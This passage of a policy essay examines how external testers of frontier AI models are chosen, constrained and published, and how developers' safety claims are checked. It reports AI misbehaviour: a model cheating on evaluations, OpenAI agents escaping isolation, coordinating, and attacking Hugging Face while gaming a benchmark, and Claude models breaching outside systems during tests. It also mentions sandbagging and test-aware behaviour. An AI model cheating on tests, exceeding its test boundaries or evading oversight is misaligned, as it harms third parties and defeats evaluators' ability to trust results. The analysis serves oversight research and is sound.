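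A regulator with the power to demand documents, such as the EU's AI Office, is in a much stronger position.

### One developer, four designs

Suppose an invented developer, Marlow, had two outside organisations test its new model:

- Pike Security tested it for cyber attack. Pike took no payment, had the model with the filters off for 18 working days and found nothing serious.
- A biosecurity company tested a helpful-only version for four days, for a fee. It found that the model gave significant help on one of five weapons-related tasks. Its contract keeps its name confidential.

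In the system card, Marlow names Pike, summarises its results and thanks "specialist partners" for their advice on biology.

| Design | What Marlow provides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options, as in version 2.0 of the G7 form | A tick for third-party red-teaming and "no" for government institutes | Somebody outside tested something |
| Open text, as in version 1 | Anything from "yes, see our system card" to a full page | Probably Pike's name, and perhaps "specialist partners" |
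| Researchers score public documents | Nothing beyond the system card | Marlow gets a point because of Pike |
| Formal demand by an authority | Both names, the contracts and the testers' reports, if the authority asks for them | Nothing, unless the authority publishes it |

The biosecurity company's finding is by far the most important fact here, and only the authority is likely to receive it. The researchers would give Marlow the same point if the company had not been involved. The AI Safety Index survey also relies mainly on fixed options, but it would do better than the G7 form because it asks for names and domains. Marlow would at least have to decide whether to list biology without a name. However, the survey doesn't ask about findings either.

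Fixed options can hide large differences between companies, even though every company chooses from the same list. On the G7 form, a company with one four-day test would tick the same box as a company with six tests of a month each. Scores from a team of researchers are more trustworthy for comparison, because the same people apply a published criterion to every company. Open-text answers are the hardest to compare, but they are the best source of unexpected facts. OpenAI could explain why METR hadn't tested GPT-5.5 only because the Future of Life Institute let it answer in its own words. A good form would therefore include a text box alongside its fixed fields.

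The work involved isn't a convincing objection to any of the questionnaires. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that all seven sections take three to four hours. When researchers score documents instead, the work shifts to them, and the 2025 transparency index took its team a year. A formal demand probably creates the most work per company, since lawyers will go over every answer, so an authority would be wise to save it for cases where the public account looks wrong.

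Companies can game all four designs, though in different ways. With fixed options, they can pick the most flattering answer that is still true. In open text, they can write at length about whatever went well, such as the number of languages their red-teamers spoke. With scored documents, they can publish exactly what the criterion requires and no more. That is partly the purpose of scoring, because if the criterion requires a tester's name, the public gets a name. But Marlow could also protect its point by keeping Pike and dropping the biosecurity company, which is the one that found a problem. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers mainly want to avoid a very low rank and see little to gain from a high one. If so, most of them will stop at the minimum. An authority is harder to fool because it can read the contract and ask again, but it may not know that the biosecurity company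 was involved.

The designs also differ in what happens to organisations that don't respond. An organisation that stops filing G7 reports can lose its place on an OECD web page, but this doesn't affect organisations that never filed. No Chinese developer is on the OECD's list, though some may not have been allowed to file, because only organisations in eligible jurisdictions can take part. If a company doesn't supply a report for the transparency index, the researchers still score it from public documents. Anthropic and Mistral both supplied reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37, more than two-thirds of its total. The new indicators explain some of that, but a company that publishes detailed system cards clearly has less to lose by ignoring a questionnaire.

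## Who controls what an external tester can publish?

The developer usually controls what an external tester can publish. An outside organisation normally signs a confidentiality agreement before testing an unreleased model, and then needs the developer's permission to publish what it learned. If a tester publishes nothing, the only reason may be that the developer refused permission.

Publication terms range from complete freedom to publish to complete secrecy, and one company can offer several at once. Most of the examples below come from the winter 2025 grading sheet of the Future of Life Institute, which surveys companies about the terms they offer.

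| Terms | Who controls the wording | Companies that reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Testers publish freely after release | The tester | Z.ai; OpenAI, for tests run independently on the released model |
| Testers publish after the company's review | The tester, within what the company allows | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| The model card includes the tester's unredacted report | The tester | Z.ai, in summer 2025 |
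| The company publishes agreed excerpts | The company | OpenAI |
| The company writes its own account | The company | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Findings stay internal | Nobody outside sees any | OpenAI, for some government findings in 2026 |

OpenAI's offer to let testers publish freely covers only tests of a model that is already on sale, which any customer could run, so it gives testers less freedom than it seems to. Google DeepMind kept the most control of any company that described its process in detail. The testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whom it didn't name, gave the company their analyses, raw data and materials. Google's own experts then rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports.

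### What OpenAI's testers agree to

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers in November 2025, so its terms are unusually easy to examine. It uses outside organisations to evaluate a model with their own methods, assessors to review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts to probe the model in their field. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

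One excerpt lets testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use is noncommercial, discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, and anything the tester discovered by using that model. The definition applies to individual versions and snapshots, and the public never gets early checkpoints or helpful-only versions. The release of GPT-5 therefore wouldn't free a tester to publish what it found with them, even though helpful-only results are often the best evidence of what a model can do.

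A different excerpt is less restrictive. It exempts noncommercial research on the publicly available version and ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. But a tester who learned something confidential about GPT-5 in July 2025 would still have to wait until July 2027 to publish it, and OpenAI has already replaced that model several times.

The excerpts also make the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who has signed it can't tell readers what it agreed to unless OpenAI allows it. Clauses like this may partly explain why Staufer and colleagues found nothing about selection, pay or conflicts of interest in the testers' own reports.

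Reviewing for factual accuracy is harder to justify than reviewing for confidentiality. It can catch real mistakes, such as a tester using the wrong settings. But a developer that dislikes a finding can nearly always dispute some fact behind it, and these contracts let the developer decide when the dispute is over. A safer arrangement would let the developer send corrections and the tester decide whether to accept them.

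OpenAI decides what goes into its system cards. It shows testers its summary before release so that they can check the facts, and it sometimes prints excerpts that both sides have agreed on. A tester who thinks the summary is misleading can object, but if OpenAI keeps the text, the tester may need OpenAI's approval to publish a rebuttal, because the rebuttal would probably draw on confidential results.

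OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, either directly or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. Payment never depends on the results.

### METR's report on GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and published a full report. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or through "rogue replication", where a model obtains and defends the resources to run independently of people. Its main measurement was a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long.

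A measurement like this is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. METR had access to GPT-5's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an automated review of that reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

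OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details and specific language about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

I have no reason to doubt him, but the first redaction does matter to a reader.

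Readers of the GPT-5 report can't tell exactly what OpenAI asserted, which matters because "we tested for this and found nothing" is a much stronger assurance than "we know of no evidence of this".

METR's November 2025 report on a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, used the same approach and shows more clearly which conclusions depended on OpenAI. The table lists some of these conclusions alongside the evidence METR gave for them.

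| Conclusion | METR's own evidence | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes | Attempts at 170 tasks | Other benchmark scores, and an assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model probably wasn't hiding its abilities | A review of 81 reasoning transcripts | An assurance that training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
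| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | Only indirect evidence, such as its unreliability on long tasks | An assurance that OpenAI didn't rely on it for critical safety functions |
| OpenAI's models would stay below a 20-hour time horizon for six months | A pessimistic projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 | Confidential information about METR's assumptions |

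METR wrote that it had assumed OpenAI's statements were true without verifying them. The time horizon is mostly METR's own finding, but the third conclusion depends almost entirely on those statements. The fourth relies on confidential information that readers can't assess.

The timetable was also tight. METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected the later checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

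OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the November report. METR says both sides informally understood that the team would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. It also says it made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

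This warning is more important than METR's assurance that the review changed nothing, because readers only see the reports that a developer approves. If a developer commissions ten tests, three go badly, and it blocks two of those three reports, the public will see eight reports, only one of them bad. All eight testers can truthfully write that the developer didn't change their conclusions. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this to METR, but METR's experience with published reports can't rule out such blocking for testers in general.

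OpenAI would have struggled to suppress the GPT-5 time horizon for long, since METR could have repeated the measurement on the public model. OpenAI could have permanently blocked only the conclusions that depended on the model's private reasoning and on the checklist, and nobody else can reproduce those conclusions.

By June 2026, one of METR's main conclusions depended even more on OpenAI, which had supplied much of the evidence for it and had some power to block it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had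 shared.

### Kinds of independence

The table compares four tests on the Future of Life Institute's four kinds of independence. It also has a column for payment, because an organisation can need a developer's money even if it has no other connection to that developer.

| Test | Affiliation | Method | Access | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Separate non-profit | METR's own | OpenAI decided | OpenAI could block parts | No fee, but free use of models |
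| METR on DeepSeek-R1 | Separate non-profit | METR's own | The public model | Free | None |
| Unnamed organisations on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outside organisations | Their own | Google decided | Google wrote the reports | Google paid them |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology on Z.ai's model | Government body | Not stated | Helpful-only, with no query limits | Free after release | Not stated |

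METR learned more from its test with OpenAI than from its test of DeepSeek-R1 but could say less about it, which is the usual trade-off. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the DeepSeek-R1 evaluation as having "no company involvement", so METR didn't need a developer's permission to publish, but it also had no developer to answer its questions.

Google's testers could choose their own methods but had no control over how Google interpreted the results. If a tester considered an output very dangerous and Google's experts rated it minor, Google's rating would go into the report.

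Developers can influence the method in less obvious ways. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. The request is sound, since poor software can make a strong model look weak. But METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly worse with Codex, where its estimated time horizon was under an hour, than with METR's own software. A tester that used only Codex would have seriously underestimated the model, so it matters that OpenAI asks for Codex as a minimum and not as a replacement for the tester's own software.

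Developers can compensate testers without paying them fees. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for "evaluations, research, and engineering". OpenAI describes free credits for using its models as a form of compensation, yet it told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that METR had no financial ties to it. METR probably depends only modestly on this support, and it discloses the arrangement, but "no financial ties" is too strong.

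A testing company that depends on developers' fees has a bigger problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that an evaluator provides less useful information because it depends on revenue from the companies it evaluates. OpenAI's rule against payment for favourable results doesn't remove this risk, because the tester still needs future contracts.

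One solution is to separate who pays from who evaluates, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) examines at length. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pool money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A tester would then depend less on any one developer. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, so someone else would need to choose the testers. Otherwise, a tester that upset one member might worry about upsetting them all.

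Even a tester with no ties to the developer may lack the means to work alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. In the African projects, groups that designed an evaluation without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it had partial independence at most. Such a group may be free to publish whatever it likes but unable to repeat its test on the next model.

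### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to define minimum conditions for independent testing. Adan and colleagues describe its 2025 standard, AEF-1, as covering access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. A tester needs at least open-ended use of the model and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

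OpenAI's arrangement with METR seems to meet the last condition in practice but not under the contract. METR chose its methods and says it kept its conclusions, but OpenAI had the right to block publication of some of them. The summaries in OpenAI's system cards don't meet the condition, since OpenAI controls the text.

In 2026 the Forum added conditions for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites the Forum for the rule that evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome. The paper proposes that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that the evaluator state whether any redaction is material to its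 conclusions. This is much better than a general right of approval, because the developer can still protect its secrets but can't remove a finding for being embarrassing, and readers know when something important is missing.

### Reasons for withholding information

Developers and testers have several good reasons not to publish everything, but these reasons apply much more strongly to some parts of a disclosure than to others. A good reason to withhold a result is seldom a good reason to withhold who did the test.

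| Reason | Tester's name | Risk domain | Method | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | No | No | Yes, for prompts and transcripts | Rarely |
| Security | Perhaps, until the tester's access ends | No | Yes, for working attacks | Until the developer fixes the flaw |
| Trade secrets | Until release | Until release | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Testers' safety or preference | Yes for individuals, rarely for organisations | No | No | No |
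| Government secrecy | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Fear of losing access | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Hazardous detail, such as a transcript about making a pathogen more dangerous, is the clearest case for withholding material. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for maximum transparency by default. But according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute would withhold datasets on biological weapons or cyber attacks, and details of jailbreaks. It is also concerned about contamination, where published test questions end up in a later model's training data and make that model's scores meaningless.

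None of this prevents a tester from publishing the number and type of tasks and the score. A high score could help terrorists choose a model, which is a fair concern if the model has weak safeguards. But terrorists can try a released model themselves, while a customer or a legislator can't easily repeat the test.

Security is also a real concern, because naming an organisation that holds a helpful-only model could tell thieves where to look for one. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two external testing partners in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. Such incidents are a good reason to demand better security from testers, but they do little to justify secrecy about who tested a model once the test is over and the developer has withdrawn access. A working attack should stay private until the developer has fixed the flaw, but the developer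 can still report that a tester found one.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. RUSI, the British defence think tank that published it, lists among the paper's main recommendations that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Google supported the project, so this isn't only the view of critics of AI companies.

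Trade secrets justify some redactions. A model's raw reasoning may reveal how the company trained it, and the Frontier Model Forum thinks developers should give assessors only the minimum information they need. METR also considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for accidental disclosures. Before release, competitors who learn that a biosecurity firm is testing a new model could infer that a launch is near. After release, a competitor would probably gain nothing from knowing the tester's name or the risk domain. The size of the fee might be commercially sensitive for the tester, but whether there was a fee is not.

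Organisations have less reason than individual experts to stay anonymous, but one of their objections to being named is understandable. A developer that writes the summary and has the final say over it can make a tester seem to endorse a model, so a cautious tester might prefer not to be named. Letting the tester approve the passage about its own work would be better than anonymity, as would naming the tester and stating that it didn't approve the summary.

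Governments have a stronger claim to secrecy, because a test may use classified knowledge of weapons, and its results could reveal what the government knows. In rare cases, the subject of a test alone might reveal a specific concern. But OpenAI already names US CAISI and UK AISI and the broad subjects they tested, apparently without harm. If results must stay secret, the developer should say that they exist and that the government asked it not to publish them. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the government or the company chose to withhold them.

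The most difficult objection is that developers will stop inviting testers if the terms become too strict. Outside the EU's rules, most access is voluntary, and METR has welcomed the chance to try out evaluations without the friction of formal oversight. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may be more willing to host an assessment if nothing about it becomes public. Access is also becoming more valuable. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models that recognise tests could behave well only while being watched, and that evaluators need access to the models' internals to detect this. A tester might reasonably give up some freedom to publish in exchange for this access.

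That trade-off could be good for safety if the developer acts on the findings, but the public can't know whether it did. The objection is also weak against disclosing testers' names and the domains they tested. OpenAI and Meta have named most or all of their testers and still get their models tested, and a developer is unlikely to cancel a test because it has to include an entry such as "Irregular, cyber attack" in a system card.

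The risk that a developer will restrict what a tester publishes about its methods and results is greater when each tester negotiates alone, because the developer can replace a demanding tester with a more compliant one. If the main testers all insisted on the same minimum terms, developers would have fewer alternatives. AEF-1 could supply those terms if testers are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet them.

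## Who checks the developer's account?

A developer usually writes both its system card and its survey answers, so agreement between them shows only that the developer is consistent. In 2025 OpenAI told both the Future of Life Institute and the OECD, in nearly identical sentences, that outside labs "add an additional layer of validation for key risks". Both answers referred readers to OpenAI's system cards. The cards and the two answers are all one source, though a reader could mistake them for three.

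### Outside review of a developer's own tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves, so it matters whether anyone outside the company checks that work. For one indicator in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute staff looked for outside experts who had verified the facts and procedures behind a company's dangerous-capability tests and judged whether the tests were good and whether the company had interpreted them fairly. The staff wrote "Not Mentioned" for all nine flagship models.

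METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used redacted and unredacted drafts to examine the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In March 2026 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for Opus 4.6, again working from an unredacted copy. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automating AI research.

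Both accounts can be true because the Index covers one model per company. For Anthropic, that model was Opus 4.7, which came after all the models METR had reviewed. METR limited its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and pointed out that it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

METR's review also differs slightly in subject from the indicator, which concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed the whole argument about risk, in which test results are only part of the evidence. A reviewer can find such an argument convincing without rerunning any tests. But METR did assess whether Anthropic's evidence was adequate and its reasoning was sound, which comes close to the second half of the indicator.

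"Not Mentioned" is therefore defensible for Opus 4.7, but it could lead readers to think that nobody outside Anthropic had ever reviewed its evidence. The institute's staff could have added a sentence about the older models, as they did on the previous page of the grading sheets. There they recorded that Anthropic had run trials with human participants for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7.

Readers can also see from METR's reviews how a developer's account changed. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences. In May, METR (2026) did the same and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review.

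The May review was fairly critical. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys were hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all the work alone. Six months later, METR found that something like this was happening at Anthropic.

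### Two reviews of one risk report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions.

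The second review came out 16 days later, on 5 November. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

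METR may have disagreed in November because it could see more, but the two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of that. Still, a reviewer who has only the developer's report can find a gap in the reasoning or a number that doesn't add up, but will have trouble finding evidence omitted from the report.

The November review was part of a larger assessment. Anthropic supplied internal data for it over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR interviewed employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

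Outsiders have limited ways to check that result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is serious if faster progress is the danger. But readers now have to trust METR on the details rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell the models.

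### Incidents that came out another way

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Hugging Face had therefore told the public about the attack before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

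On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models, including Opus 4.7, had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. IT Pro credits the Hugging Face breach with starting a wave of similar admissions, so if OpenAI's agents had attacked a less open company, Anthropic might have disclosed its incidents later, or not at all.

The AI Safety Index survey would probably not have revealed any of this. Its questions on external testing cover the testers, their access and the terms they worked under, but not whether anything went wrong during a test. The Index's indicator for major safety incidents depends on public reports, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face and almost two months before Anthropic's disclosure.

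A system card wouldn't have helped much either, because an incident that happens or comes to light after a model's release will appear in the card only if the developer revises it.

A harder problem with both documents is that a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A company that hadn't looked would have honestly answered "no" to a question such as "Did a model act outside the boundaries of any test?" A better version would also cover who checked the test logs and how many they checked. This is also a reason to let developers or testers keep logs.

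The number of unreported incidents could be large. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro. OpenAI may contest both the number and the description, and the 80 may include minor events. But a state attorney general, unlike someone running a survey, can demand internal records in a lawsuit.

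### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published their findings on 26 August. Two METR staff members worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

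Even this brief investigation produced facts that no card contains. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had been able to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators used records of the agents' actions, so their account didn't rest only on OpenAI's description.

The main limit was the amount of material. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these analyses often missed key details, or were wrong or overconfident.

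This matters little for the count of attackers, where an error of 50 would hardly change the overall findings. It matters more for METR's conclusion that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. Readers should treat that conclusion as more tentative, because identifying motives depends on judgement, where the AI analysts were weakest.

An investigator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they had been closely involved with the METR report. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, saying they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders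 can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, the next investigators may learn less even if OpenAI gives them more time.

Outsiders can test a model after its release without anyone's permission, as FAR.AI does for its public leaderboard. But they can't test versions that stay inside the company or check what happened during an earlier test.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

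In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The two companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* recalls that Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI supported "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but could discourage other employees from speaking frankly.

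Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and ten days later it announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and system access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

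These are the strongest terms either company has announced. They also address an objection to METR's earlier work at OpenAI, where the company could block conclusions that depended on non-public information. However, Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it back.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty appears not to meet that condition because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic.

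Faculty may also have less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate. Reuters doesn't say which group Faculty belongs to. If Anthropic treats Faculty as new, it can refuse to approve reports from the evaluator with which it has the closest commercial ties.

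### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets the terms for three of them beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own assessments without approval, after limited redactions |
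| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | What it learns, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

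METR, the fourth organisation, is assessing a single training run for misaligned behaviour and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Apollo Research, which has the most detailed task, will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that overseers could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth checking because OpenAI could use them to argue that its models are safe to run inside the company. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

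One of Apollo's rules covers what OpenAI employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, or if Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned the monitoring system. This is still much better than a confidentiality agreement that also hides the refusal.

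These arrangements don't amount to the access that Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee without that approval couldn't discuss a problem in detail without the company knowing.

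OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a fair reply for a pilot, but Altman had promised "employee-like access", and a researcher employed at OpenAI doesn't need the company's approval to talk to each colleague.

Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over another matter.) The criticism applies most strongly to Goodfire, whose work will mainly help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training. That could make the models safer, but it is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so it shouldn't count as a check on OpenAI's claims.

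Zvi identifies a different gap in that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is an auditor's job. If a system card falsely stated that every external test had finished before release, these evaluators might find out by accident, but nobody has asked them to check.

### The White House accord

In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

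Because of the word "or", a company could hire an evaluator to test one model and never let an auditor compare its public statements with its records. OpenAI cites its four embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, but none of these assessments is an audit.

The accord lets each company choose its auditor or evaluator. CNBC notes that nobody has settled how to fund these organisations, what access they will get or how they will report. A company could therefore keep its promise by choosing a sympathetic firm, limiting its access and keeping its report confidential. The accord may still have some effect on companies such as Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which hadn't announced embedded evaluators, because customers and journalists can now ask them to name their auditor.

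### Proposals to regulate the checkers

Two California bills from 2025 address the organisations that do the checking. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. That would have given developers a reason to be checked, and the state would have had some control over who checked them. But developers could have chosen among the approved bodies, which would have given each body a commercial reason to be the easiest to satisfy. Because of the legal protection, a lenient certificate would also have weakened the claims of anyone the model harmed.

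AB 1405 is narrower. Its 2025 version would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register like this would help readers check whether a little-known auditor had a bad record. It wouldn't by itself give the auditor access to anything, and the developer would still choose which enrolled auditor to hire. Illinois's audit law, which does require developers to hire an auditor, has no such register.

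The most ambitious proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which came out in January 2026 with 47 co-authors. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes it as the founding framework of AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

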